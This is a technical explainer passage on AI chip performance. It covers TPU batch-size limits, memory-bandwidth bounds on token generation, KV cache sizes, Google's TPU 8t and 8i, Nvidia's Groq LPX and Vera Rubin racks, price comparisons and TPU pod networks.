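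Fully connected network A had to return 99% of its answers within 7 milliseconds. A larger batch makes better use of a chip, but every request in it has to wait for the whole batch to finish.

| | CPU | GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size close to the 7 ms limit | 16 | 16 | 200 |
| Time within which 99% of answers arrive | 7.2 ms | 6.7 ms | 7.0 ms |
| Answers a second | 5,482 | 13,461 | 225,000 |
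| Batch size for maximum throughput | 64 | 64 | 250 |
| Time within which 99% of answers arrive | 21.3 ms | 8.3 ms | 10.0 ms |
| Answers a second | 13,194 | 36,465 | 280,000 |
| Share of maximum throughput reached close to the limit | 42% | 37% | 80% |

The CPU and GPU had to use batches of 16 to stay close to the limit on the slowest 1% of response times, so they fell far short of their maximum throughput. The TPU processed 200 inputs in about the same time. It also has no caches, branch prediction or similar features, which shorten the average response time but make individual times vary. That variation makes the limit harder to meet.

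The same limits kept the TPU below its ridge of 1,350. Its designers had made the on-chip buffer large enough to run fully connected networks in batches of up to 2,048, which would have passed the ridge. In 2014 some people at Google expected interactive services to accept such batches, but the developers preferred faster answers. The developers of recurrent network B asked for a limit of 10 milliseconds in 2014 and had cut it to 7 by the time they moved the network to the TPU.

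Even so, the TPU was faster than the GPU on five of the six networks. Counting the time the host computer spent communicating with each accelerator, the TPU was as fast as one K80 chip on recurrent network B and 60 times as fast on fully connected network B. The gap on fully connected network B was so wide in large part because the GPU ran that network at a third of the CPU's speed, while the TPU ran it 18.5 times as fast as the CPU. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as the CPU.

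The comparison put the CPU at a slight disadvantage because it ran the networks in floating point. When Google converted one of them to 8-bit integers, it ran about 3.5 times as fast on the CPU. If all six had gained as much, the TPU's lead over the CPU would have shrunk from 29 times to about 8. Google also ran the K80 without its faster clock setting, but that setting made recurrent network B only 1.4 times as fast, for 1.3 times the power.

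The TPU beat a CPU with 1.5 times its memory bandwidth and a GPU, the K80, with almost five times, while using an eighth or less of its own arithmetic units on most of the work. Its peak arithmetic rate was more than 30 times the K80's, and 8-bit MAC units are so small and use so little power that leaving most of them idle cost Google little. A workload with low utilisation can therefore still be cheap to run, though a better-balanced chip could run it for less.

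### Simulating a faster memory

Jouppi and colleagues used a performance model to estimate the effect of increasing one feature of the chip at a time, up to four times its real value. The model's results differed from measurements on the real chip by 8% on average. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the six networks three times as fast on average. Quadrupling the clock speed roughly doubled the speed of the convolutional networks but did almost nothing for the fully connected and recurrent ones. Those two kinds made up 90% of the work, so a faster clock would have helped little overall.

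They also simulated a TPU with the K80's type of memory, which would have given it more than five times the bandwidth and moved the ridge point from 1,350 to 250. The weighted average speed was 3.9 times as high, or 3.2 times after allowing for communication with the host. The chip would have been about 10% larger, and a server with four TPUs would have drawn about 900 watts instead of 861. On these figures the first TPU had too little memory bandwidth for its workload, which they attribute to the 15-month schedule. TPU v2, which followed in 2017, used HBM at 700 GB a second, about 20 times the first TPU's rate.

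### The batch size that a language model needs

The same reasoning works for language models, with some changes of unit. Their engineers count multiplications and additions separately, and a weight in bfloat16 takes two bytes, so the two factors of two cancel. They also count the activations that the chip reads from HBM and the results it writes back. For a layer with D inputs and F neurons that processes B tokens together,

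$$\text{Intensity}=\frac{2BDF}{2BD+2DF+2BF}\approx B$$

as long as B is much smaller than D and F. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* applies this to TPU v5e, a smaller chip that Google sells mainly for serving. It does 197 trillion bfloat16 operations a second and reads 820 GB a second from HBM, so its ridge is at 240 operations per byte. A layer stops waiting for memory when the chip processes more than about 240 tokens at once. It makes no difference whether the tokens come from one text or from 240. The approximation weakens for small layers. By the exact formula, a 4,096×4,096 layer needs 272 tokens and a 1,024×1,024 layer about 450.

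This estimate assumes that the chip fetches the next weights while it computes with the current ones. If the two jobs overlap perfectly, a layer takes as long as the slower one. Without any overlap, it takes the sum of their times, which is at most twice as long, so the estimate is useful for planning even when the software is imperfect.

Short number formats lower the threshold only if the weights are stored in fewer bits than the chip uses to multiply. Storing weights in 8 bits and multiplying in bfloat16 halves the bytes to load, so the threshold on TPU v5e falls to 120 tokens. With 4-bit weights it falls to 60. If both the weights and the multiplication use 8 bits, the chip runs twice as fast and needs weights twice as often, so the threshold returns to about 243 tokens.

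Where the weights are stored matters far more. On-chip memory feeds the array about 22 times as fast as HBM, so a layer whose weights are already on the chip needs a batch of only 11 tokens to keep the array busy. How To Scale Your Model puts the batch size nearer 20 in practice, because the same connection also has to carry other data. If the weights had to come from the host computer's memory, a Trillium chip would need a batch of about 61,000 tokens.

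On-chip memory is too small for most weights, though. A single layer of 16,384×4,096 8-bit weights takes up half of Ironwood's on-chip memory. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to do without DRAM by filling very large chips with on-chip memory, but language models soon outgrew it and both companies had to add external DRAM (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

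Adding on-chip memory helps in steps, each time another useful set of weights fits on the chip. *Coco* (2026) describes an AI assistant that runs chip simulations. One of its test cases compared Ironwood with TPU 8i, the newer serving chip, which has three times the on-chip memory. The models were mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The larger memory helped only models with fewer than 64 experts, and only when answers had to arrive within two seconds. In those cases the experts' weights just fitted on the chip, so the array no longer had to wait for HBM.

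### Training, reading and writing

Whether a language model reaches the threshold depends on the task. In training, a batch might contain 512 texts of 4,096 tokens spread over 128 chips, which gives each chip 16,384 tokens, far above 240. A trained model processes all the tokens in a user's prompt together, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens keeps the array busy even for a single user.

When the model writes the answer, however, it produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The batch therefore contains only one token from each text, and to get past 240 the chip has to serve more than 240 users at once. It must then also store and reread a separate KV cache for each user, which holds the intermediate values that attention needs from that user's earlier tokens. When every item in a batch has its own matrix, as here, the chip does only about two operations per byte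 in 8-bit numbers, whatever the batch size. A bigger batch therefore reduces the memory traffic per user for the weights but not for the KV cache.

Ma and Patterson accordingly describe reading the prompt as often compute-bound and producing tokens as inherently memory-bound. How To Scale Your Model reaches the same conclusion in a worked example for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. On 16 TPU v5e chips with texts of 8,192 tokens, memory limits the speed in almost every configuration. Reading the weights takes most of the time when batches are small, and reading the KV cache takes most of it when they are large.

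### The floor on time per token

If a model uses all its weights for every token, the chips must read every weight at least once before the next token can appear. That gives a lower bound on the time per token, which no amount of extra arithmetic can reduce:

$$\text{Time per token}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{bytes of weights}}{\text{number of chips}\times\text{bandwidth per chip}}$$

A model with 200 billion weights in bfloat16 takes up 400 GB. Split across 32 TPU v4 chips, that is 12.5 GB per chip, which takes about 10 milliseconds to read at 1.23 TB a second, so no user can receive more than about 100 tokens a second. *How To Scale Your Model* finds that real systems usually come within a factor of 1.5 of this kind of estimate, unless the batch is large or the chips have to exchange a lot of data.

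Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives a bandwidth of 7,380 GB a second per chip, six times that of TPU v4. Thirty-two Ironwood chips would read the same model in 1.7 milliseconds, which would allow almost 600 tokens a second. But four are enough to hold the model, and four need at least 13.6 milliseconds to read it, which limits them to 74 tokens a second. That is slower than the 32 older chips, which have more total bandwidth. Storing the weights in 8 bits halves the minimum read time on four Ironwood chips to 6.8 milliseconds.

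This follows generally from how TPUs have grown. The next table takes its bandwidths and capacities from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, *How To Scale Your Model* and Google Cloud's documentation. The last two columns are calculated from these figures and peak bfloat16 speeds.

| Chip | HBM (GB) | Bandwidth (GB a second) | Tokens per batch to stop waiting for HBM | Time to read all of HBM once |
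|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 16 | 700 | 66 | 23 ms |
| TPU v3 | 32 | 900 | 137 | 36 ms |
| TPU v4 | 32 | 1,200 | 229 | 27 ms |
| TPU v5e | 16 | 820 | 240 | 20 ms |
| TPU v5p | 96 | 2,765 | 166 | 35 ms |
| Trillium | 32 | 1,638 | 560 | 20 ms |
| Ironwood | 192 | 7,380 | 313 | 26 ms |

Between TPU v2 and Ironwood, peak arithmetic speed grew fiftyfold and memory bandwidth about tenfold, so the batch needed to keep the array busy rose almost fivefold. Memory capacity grew about as fast as bandwidth. A chip whose memory is full of weights therefore takes about as long to read them as it did in 2017, and can generate at most 30 to 50 tokens a second for each user. To generate them faster, a chip must leave part of its memory empty or use it for other data.

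The same limit applies to the eighth generation. Gupta and Mugazambi report that TPU 8i has 288 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 8,601 GB a second, so reading all of it takes 33 milliseconds. Its 4-bit arithmetic helps by making models smaller. In FP4 the 200-billion-weight model shrinks to 100 GB, fits on a single TPU 8i and takes at least 11.6 milliseconds to read. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists a larger version, TPU 8i Max, as coming soon, with double the arithmetic throughput, on-chip memory and HBM bandwidth. That would halve the minimum read time for a given model and leave the ridge point unchanged.

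Software can get below the floor on time per token by spreading one reading of the weights over several tokens. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, describe speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens that match what it would have produced and discards the rest. Checking five tokens takes hardly longer than producing one, because reading the weights takes most of the time and the array would otherwise be mostly idle. The gain depends on how often the small model predicts correctly.

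A mixture-of-experts model can also run faster than the estimate, since it reads only the weights that its tokens need. Ibarra and colleagues measured Ironwood serving Qwen3.5, an open mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights, in 8-bit floating point. The software they describe divides the model across eight devices, which make up four Ironwood chips. Reading every weight would then take 13 milliseconds and limit each user to about 75 tokens a second. They report 100 tokens a second per user, without speculative decoding. If that measurement used the same four chips, the model must have skipped a good part of its weights at each step.

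Buying more bandwidth is the obvious remedy, but it is getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson find that the price of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks of memory chips are harder to manufacture. The price of ordinary DRAM roughly halved on both measures between 2022 and 2025. All kinds of memory became more expensive in 2026 as demand surged, but Ma and Patterson expect HBM and DRAM prices to keep diverging. They also expect arithmetic speed to keep growing faster than bandwidth, as it did on Nvidia's GPUs between 2012 and 2022, when peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold and bandwidth 17-fold.

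## Chips for training and chips for serving

Producing text for users needs much more memory bandwidth per operation than training does, so a chip balanced for one job wastes money on the other. For most of the TPU's history, Google roughly alternated between chips suited to serving and chips suited to training, according to ServeTheHome. In April 2026, Google announced one of each together.

### Training

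Developers can use very large batches during training because nobody is waiting for an individual answer. The chip in the example above processes 16,384 tokens each time it reads the weights, about 50 times as many as Ironwood needs to avoid being limited by HBM bandwidth. Extra memory bandwidth would mostly go unused.

Training runs faster on chips with more arithmetic capacity and faster links between them. Each step runs the batch forward through the network, then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients, and both passes need large matrix multiplications. Thousands of chips share this work and must combine their results before updating the weights, so slow links leave the arithmetic units idle. The HBM still has to be large, because each chip keeps many activations from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them.

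### Reading the prompt and producing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases, reading the prompt during prefill and producing tokens during decode. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, and memory bandwidth limits decode.

Prompt reading determines how long users wait for the first token, and token production determines how fast the rest of the answer appears. The two phases also interfere with each other when they share a chip, since a long prompt from one user can delay other users' tokens.

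Many services therefore use one group of chips to read prompts and another to produce the tokens, with the first sending its KV cache to the second. Ibarra and colleagues report that Google has served its Gemini models this way for years, but only recently began making the software available to outside customers. Each group can have its own batch size, number of chips and kind of chip. Nvidia now sells its newest systems with different kinds of chip for the two groups.

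### The size of the KV cache

The KV cache stores the keys and values of a user's earlier tokens, which do not change, so the chip calculates them only once. Without it, a model that writes 1,000 tokens after an 8,000-token prompt would reprocess the whole text at every step, for a total of about 8.5 million tokens instead of 9,000.

Attention layers have several heads, which are copies of the calculation that run side by side with different weights. The cache for one token takes up

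$$\text{bytes per token}=2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{numbers per head}\times\text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers, or 164 kB in an 8-bit format. A text of 8,192 tokens takes 1.34 GB. The later Llama 3.1 70B has the same dimensions and accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, which would take 21 GB for a single user.

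The weights take another 70 GB at 8 bits per weight, but all users share them. The next table shows how many users fit in the remaining HBM on one chip.

| Tokens in each user's text | KV cache per user | Users on one Ironwood (192 GB) | Users on one TPU 8i (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 GB | 744 | 1,330 |
| 8,192 | 1.34 GB | 90 | 162 |
| 100,000 | 16.4 GB | 7 | 13 |

Ironwood needs a batch of about 313 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy, but at 8,192 tokens per text it has room for only 90 users' caches. Reading the weights and all 90 caches takes 26 milliseconds. Multiplying by the weights for 90 tokens would take less than 3 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic units would be idle about nine-tenths of the time.

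Model designers have reduced the size of the cache. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads that share 8 key-value heads, and its cache would be eight times as large without that sharing. Qwen3.5, the open model that Ibarra and colleagues tested, has 32 query heads and only 2 key-value heads. Some of its layers also replace attention with a method that keeps a fixed-size state for each user, however long the text.

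An AI agent may call tools and read the results hundreds of times, and each round adds to the text. If the service keeps the KV cache between rounds, it only has to process the new text. HBM often can't hold all of these caches, so services move them to the host computer's DRAM and fetch them back when the agent continues.

### TPU 8t and TPU 8i

Vahdat writes that Google started planning separate chips for training and serving several years ago, when it expected demand for serving to rise. TPU 8t is for training and TPU 8i is for serving. Gupta and Mugazambi give the specifications of both. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others, assuming weights are stored in the same number format used for the arithmetic.

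| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate (trillion operations a second) | 4,614 in FP8 | 12,600 in FP4 | 10,100 in FP4 |
| HBM (GB) | 192 | 216 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB a second) | 7,380 | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| On-chip memory (MB) | 128 | 128 | 384 |
| HBM bytes read per 1,000 operations at peak | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tokens per batch to stop waiting for HBM | 313 | 483 | 294 |

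TPU 8t has less memory bandwidth than its predecessor, Ironwood, and the same amount of on-chip memory. Google instead increased its arithmetic throughput and doubled the speed of its links. TPU 8i has 20% less arithmetic throughput than 8t, but a third more HBM capacity and bandwidth and three times the on-chip memory. It also uses a different network, Boardfly, which shortens the path between distant chips.

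TPU 8t keeps SparseCores, special-purpose units that look up entries in the large tables that recommendation models use. On TPU 8i, Google replaced them with a unit that combines results from several chips. ServeTheHome reports that Google said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that it separated the designs partly because circuits a job doesn't use still take up chip area and some of the power budget.

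The split is a matter of degree, and both chips can run either job. Google also recommends 8i for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores, because much of that work is generating tokens.

Even 8i needs nearly 300 users at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, about as many as Ironwood. It is faster mainly because FP4 reduces the number of bytes it has to read, as with the 200-billion-weight model in the previous section. Google says it sized the on-chip memory for the KV caches of reasoning models at production scale. A single chip's 384 MB would hold only about 2,300 tokens of Llama 3 70B's cache in 8 bits, even if it held nothing else. The claim makes more sense for a large installation, since 1,024 chips have 393 GB of on-chip memory in total, enough for about 290 users with 8,192 tokens each.

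Google claims that 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar in large-scale training, and that 8i delivers up to 80% more than Ironwood in serving, particularly for large mixture-of-experts models that have to answer quickly. It also claims up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt for both chips. Google has not published the number formats behind these comparisons. The 2.7 figure is also the ratio of 8t's peak performance in FP4 to Ironwood's in FP8, and training runs that keep many calculations in higher precision may gain less. 8i's bandwidth is only 17% higher than Ironwood's, so most of the 80% gain must come from smaller number formats, the on-chip memory, the network or the price.

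In November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more Google systems. TPU 8i Max, which Google intends for very long texts, doubles the resources of TPU 8i to about 20,200 trillion FP4 operations a second, 768 MB of on-chip memory and 17,200 GB a second of HBM bandwidth. It does this by putting two chips in one package, according to *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* (Tom's Hardware). TPU 8tx is for small training jobs and for customers, such as governments and regulated companies, that need to keep their models and data confidential while serving the models. It uses AMD host processors, while 8t and 8i use Google's own Arm-based ones. Google Cloud lists all four eighth-generation systems as coming soon, without dates, although in April Google had promised 8t and 8i by the end of the year.

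### Keeping the weights on the chip

The Groq and Cerebras chips in the previous section run a model from on-chip memory, which avoids the wait for HBM. Nvidia now sells Groq's design as the Groq 3. According to Nvidia's March 2026 introduction to the chip, it has 500 MB of on-chip memory that delivers 150 TB a second. An LPX rack holds 256 of them. The next table compares one Groq 3 with one Ironwood, both in 8-bit formats.

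| | Ironwood | Groq 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that holds the weights | 192 GB of HBM | 0.5 GB on the chip |
| Bandwidth of that memory (TB a second) | 7.4 | 150 |
| Time to read all of it once | 26 milliseconds | 3.3 microseconds |
| Tokens per batch to stop waiting for memory | 313 | 4 |
| Chips needed to hold DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 1,370 |

DeepSeek R1, an open mixture-of-experts model, has 685 billion weights, according to The Cryptonomist (2026). In 8 bits, the weights need six LPX racks, not counting the KV cache. In FP4 they would still need three. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of on-chip memory, so R1 would need 16 of these chips in 8 bits. A model with 2 trillion 8-bit weights would need 16 LPX racks, or about 4,000 Groq chips.

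In return, a very small batch is enough to keep the chip busy, so each user can receive tokens very quickly. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had run Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion weights, on an LPX system. It measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of input, and almost the same speed, 3,382, with 10,000. One Ironwood chip needs at least 4.2 milliseconds to read this model's weights in 8 bits, so without speculative decoding it could produce at most about 240 tokens a second for a user. At the LPX system's speed, a coding agent writes 5,000 tokens in 1.5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds at a more ordinary 100 tokens a second.

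At 3,431 tokens a second, the chips have less than 0.3 milliseconds for each token, and the main difficulty becomes exchanging many small pieces of data within that time. On most systems, setting up a small transfer can take longer than sending it. Groq's compiler avoids this by planning every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so no chip has to request data or wait for a free link. This works because the hardware is deterministic, meaning that every instruction takes a known time.

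Serving each user this fast takes a lot of hardware. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that an LPX rack produces 11,000 tokens a second in total on a 31-billion-weight model. That would serve only about three users at 3,431 tokens a second each.

### How Nvidia divides serving between chips

Nvidia first planned a specialised chip for reading prompts, the Rubin CPX, which it announced in September 2025. The chip had a lot of arithmetic capacity and relatively little memory bandwidth (Patel, Nishball and Chen, *Another Giant Leap*, 2025), so it could use cheaper memory than HBM. In December 2025 Nvidia made a $20 billion deal to license Groq's technology and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. When journalists asked about CPX in 2026, Nvidia's representatives said the company was concentrating instead on the Groq chips (ServeTheHome),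 which are specialised for producing tokens rather than reading prompts.

Its Vera Rubin racks, each with 72 Rubin GPUs, now work alongside LPX racks. Nvidia describes three ways to share the work:

- The GPUs read the prompt and hand over the KV cache once, and the Groq chips produce every token. The Groq chips must then hold both the weights and the cache in on-chip memory, so this suits fairly small models.
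- The GPUs read the prompt, keep the KV cache and calculate attention for each new token, while the Groq chips run the feed-forward layers. These are the layers that multiply by fixed weights between one attention layer and the next.
- The two share speculative decoding, with the small model on the Groq chips and the large one on the GPUs.

Running attention on GPUs and the feed-forward layers on Groq chips suits large models because almost all of their weights are in the feed-forward layers. In DeepSeek R1, 669 billion of the 685 billion weights (97.7%) are in these layers. The GPUs' large HBM holds the KV cache, which grows with every user and every token, and the Groq chips' fast memory holds the feed-forward weights, which all users share.

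This arrangement requires constant traffic between the racks. The Cryptonomist calculates that a model with 40 layers needs 40 round trips for each token. Nvidia gives 400 tokens a second for each user as a target for very large models. At that speed, each round trip can take only about 60 microseconds, including the calculation at both ends.

Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin with LPX produces up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its previous-generation GB200 rack. That figure is for a model with 2 trillion weights serving each user at 400 tokens a second, a speed at which GPU racks are inefficient. According to ServeTheHome's account of Nvidia's conference talk, LPX's Groq chips raise the top speed per user by up to five times, but total output per watt falls as more of the work moves to them. GPUs alone are still more efficient for customers who can accept slower responses.

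Providers can charge more for fast tokens, and the market for them grew in 2026. *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, describes the market in August. Nvidia had begun full production of LPX racks, and the cloud company Nebius planned to start using them later in the year. OpenAI was offering an "Ultrafast" mode on Cerebras chips and promising 750 tokens a second. AMD had said it would combine its racks with Cerebras chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would give Groq chips about a quarter of the datacenter space meant for coding and use Vera Rubin for the rest. Groq continues as a serving company and now installs Nvidia's LPX and Vera Rubin racks.

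### Outside comparisons of price and speed

In September 2026 Ibarra and colleagues published the first outside test of Ironwood's serving performance, in the newsletter SemiAnalysis. They ran Qwen3.5 on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs, and Ironwood delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar. All the tests used FP8, about 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, and the same chips for both phases of serving, without speculative decoding.

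| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 tokens a second per user: tokens a second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| At 20 tokens a second per user: average wait for the first token | 5.4 s | 3.8 s | 2.4 s |
| At 100 tokens a second per user: cost per million tokens | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| At a median response time of 20 seconds: cost per million tokens | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

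The token counts include the input, so they are about nine times the number of tokens generated. Ironwood's 50% advantage over the B200 applies at 20 tokens a second per user, where its advantage over the B300 was 96%. At 100 tokens a second, Ironwood processes 23% more tokens per dollar than the B200, based on the costs in the table. The advantage is only 8% with a median response time of 20 seconds, and at around 30 seconds the B200 was cheaper.

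Ironwood leads mostly because it costs less. Its throughput was about 5% higher than the GPUs' at 20 tokens a second, and over most of the range it was no faster. The costs come from SemiAnalysis's model of buying and running each chip. SemiAnalysis's *Internal vs external TCO* estimates that Ironwood costs Google itself $1.03 an hour, which raises the lead over the B200 from 50% to 77%. The published ratios imply costs of about $1.21 an hour for an AI laboratory that buys Ironwood, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. A company that rents chips by the hour would face different prices, and another chip might give it more throughput per dollar.

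The test used the same number format and serving method for all the chips, but other conditions favoured Google. Ironwood ran unreleased software that Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning, much of it for this one model. The B200 and B300 can also compute in FP4, which Ironwood cannot, and Nvidia keeps its lead when they do, though the answers are somewhat worse. The workload consisted of separate random texts, so it did not measure how well the chips reuse KV caches in long agent sessions.

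Ibarra and colleagues also compared Ironwood with Nvidia's GB300 rack, which joins 72 GPUs, but called the comparison "apples to bananas". The GB300 used separate chips for the two phases of serving, and Ironwood did not because Google's public software could not yet do this well. However, the comparison favoured Ironwood by charging it at Google's own cost. The GB300 performed about 30% better per dollar at medium response times, and the two were close at short and long ones.

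*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, July 2026) reports that early samples of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack delivered five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack when running DeepSeek R1. These tests used a different model from the Ironwood tests and did not include TPUs, so the two sets of results cannot be combined.

The LPX result for Gemma 4 has a similar weakness. Nvidia advertises LPX as four times as fast as the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* says that Artificial Analysis tested Nvidia's system on a private service before its release, while the competitors' figures came from public services with paying customers. The result shows how fast LPX can run a 31-billion-weight model when Nvidia operates it, but not its cost per token. SemiAnalysis plans to use FP4 on both sides when it tests the TPU 8i chip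 against Nvidia's.

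## Networks between chips and models that use part of their weights

A model with 2 trillion 8-bit weights takes up 2,000 GB, so it has to be split across at least 11 Ironwood chips, even without KV caches. Training usually uses thousands of chips. The chips must constantly exchange data over links much slower than their own memory. Ironwood's six links can send a combined 600 GB a second, while its HBM delivers 7,380 GB a second. The cost of running a model on many chips therefore depends on which chips have to exchange data and how often.

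### Three kinds of exchange

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to split training across chips. In pipeline parallelism, each chip computes a few layers and passes the activations to the chip that has the next layers, so this traffic only goes between neighbours.

In data parallelism, every chip has a full copy of the weights and works on its own share of the examples. After each training step, the chips add up their gradients so that the copies stay identical. Engineers call this operation an all-reduce, and chips can do it by sending data only to their neighbours. Suppose four chips form a ring, and each cuts its gradient into four parts. At each step around the ring, every chip passes one part to the right, and the receiving chip adds its own numbers for that part. After three steps, each chip has the finished sum for one part, and three more steps pass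 the finished parts around the ring. Each chip has then sent one and a half times the size of its gradient. This figure rises with the length of the ring but stays below two.

Model parallelism splits the weight matrices across chips. For ordinary layers, the chips can combine their partial results by summing them. But if each input needs different weights, every chip may need to send data to any other chip at the same time. This all-to-all exchange strains the network most, because the data has to travel long distances and can't be summed along the way.

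### The torus

Google wires its training TPUs as a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up. Joining the edges halves the longest distance along each side. Each chip links to four neighbours in the two-dimensional version and six in the three-dimensional version, which Google has used for its training pods since TPU v4. A chip needs the same number of links however large the pod grows, so How To Scale Your Model describes TPUs as far cheaper and simpler to wire together than GPUs. Nvidia's H100 systems use switches to put up to 256 GPUs within one hop of each other.

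The drawback of a torus is that data may have to make many hops between chips. In a 1,024-chip torus measuring 8×8×16, for example, each row wraps round, so the farthest chip is half a row away along each dimension and the longest path is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Gupta and Mugazambi give a longest path of seven hops for the same number of chips in TPU 8i's Boardfly network.

Long paths also use up capacity, since a message that makes eight hops occupies eight links. Engineers measure this effect with bisection bandwidth, the total capacity of the links that cross a cut through the middle of the network. In an all-to-all exchange, half of each chip's data has to cross that cut. The pod sizes and bandwidths in the next table come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, and the last column is calculated from them.

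| Chip | Chips in a full pod | All links of one chip (GB a second) | Bisection bandwidth of the pod (GB a second) | Most each chip can send in an all-to-all (GB a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 256 | 248 | 1,984 | 31 |
| TPU v3 | 1,024 | 280 | 4,480 | 18 |
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | 300 | 25,600 | 25 |
| TPU v5p | 8,960 | 600 | 64,000 | 29 |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 600 | 76,800 | 33 |

An Ironwood chip does fifty times as much bfloat16 arithmetic per second as a TPU v2, but in an all-to-all exchange across a full pod it can send data hardly any faster. Most jobs use only a slice of the pod, where the limit is less severe. In a 4×4×4 slice, each Ironwood chip could send 200 GB a second. The limit doesn't affect an all-reduce, because each chip sends data only to its neighbours.

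### Rewiring a pod with mirrors

A torus also handles broken parts poorly, because one missing chip interrupts several rings at once. The weak point is usually the host computer, which serves four TPUs, so a job on 1,024 chips depends on 256 hosts. If each host works 99% of the time and hosts fail independently, all 256 are working at once only about 8% of the time.

Since TPU v4, Google has dealt with this by building pods from 4×4×4 cubes of chips, with one cube per rack. Electrical cables connect the chips inside a cube. The 96 links that leave its six faces run through optical fibres to switches, where tiny mirrors steer the light from one fibre into another. The mirrors take milliseconds to move. If a host fails, the software can swap in a healthy cube from elsewhere in the building to form a complete torus. On TPU 8t, according to ServeTheHome, the system drops the bad chip, assigns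 a spare, reloads the last saved state of the training run and carries on.

On TPU v4, with hosts working 99% of the time, this lets a 4,096-chip pod run three 1,024-chip jobs, with the remaining quarter as spares. Ironwood's unusual pod size of 9,216 chips comes from the same reasoning. It fits four 2,048-chip jobs with 16 cubes left over.

The mirrors also let users choose the shape of their slice. A long, thin slice suits pipeline parallelism, and a cube suits all-to-all traffic. For slices with unequal sides, Google can cross over some of the links between cubes to make a "twisted" torus, which raised all-to-all throughput by a factor of 1.63 on 4×4×8 chips and 1.31 on 4×8×8. Jouppi and colleagues report that a language model trained 2.3 times as fast on 512 chips as it did with a novice's setup, after a search changed both the shape of the slice and the way the model was divided. For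 GPT-3, the search made training 1.2 times as fast as an expert's setup.

The optical parts together make up less than 5% of a TPU v4 pod's cost and less than 3% of its power. They are cheap partly because a mirror only connects one fibre to one other fibre for the length of a job and never reads or redirects individual messages. The switches can repair or reshape a torus, but traffic still has to pass from chip to chip.

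### Lookup tables and the SparseCore

Recommendation models, which Google uses for advertising, search ranking and YouTube, were the first big source of all-to-all traffic on TPUs. Their inputs are mostly categories, such as the words in a search query. The model looks up each category in a table to get a list of numbers, called an embedding. Jouppi and colleagues give the example of a table with 80,000 rows, one for each word, and 100 numbers in each row.

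A lookup is mathematically a matrix multiplication. The input is a row of 80,000 numbers, all zeros except for a single 1, and multiplying it by the table picks out one row. The multiplication would take 8 million MACs, but reading the row directly takes 100 memory reads and no multiplication. A systolic array doesn't help here, because the speed depends on how fast the chip can fetch many small, scattered pieces of memory. The tables of one model can take up several terabytes, so they have to be spread over many chips, and each example needs rows from a different set of chips.

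Google's training chips have had SparseCores to do these lookups since TPU v2. Each of the four SparseCores on a TPU v4 has 16 small compute tiles, and each tile has its own channel to the HBM and can keep many memory requests going at once. The matrix units can work on the dense layers while the SparseCores do the lookups. Together, the four SparseCores take up about 5% of the chip's area and power.

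Jouppi and colleagues tested the SparseCores on one of Google's recommendation models, using 128 chips. When they moved the tables off the TPUs into the memory of ordinary processors, the model trained five to seven times more slowly. That difference reflects the fast HBM and the links between the chips as well as the SparseCore circuits. The alternative was also weak, because four TPUs share the memory bandwidth of a single host. Still, a gain of that size for a twentieth of the chip is well worth it for Google, where recommendation models made up about a quarter of the training workload in 2022.

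TPU v4's three-dimensional torus network has two to four times the bisection bandwidth of TPU v3's network for the same number of chips, and this alone made embeddings 1.1 to 2 times as fast. Speed also depends on how well the model fits the chip. The SparseCores were idle about 25% of the time in the original version of Google's test model because they were waiting for the dense layers. An automated search made the model over 10% faster by shifting work from the dense layers to the embedding tables.

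By 2026 Transformers made up 74% of Google's training work, and the SparseCore was being used for other jobs, such as running all-reduces and finding the largest values in a list.

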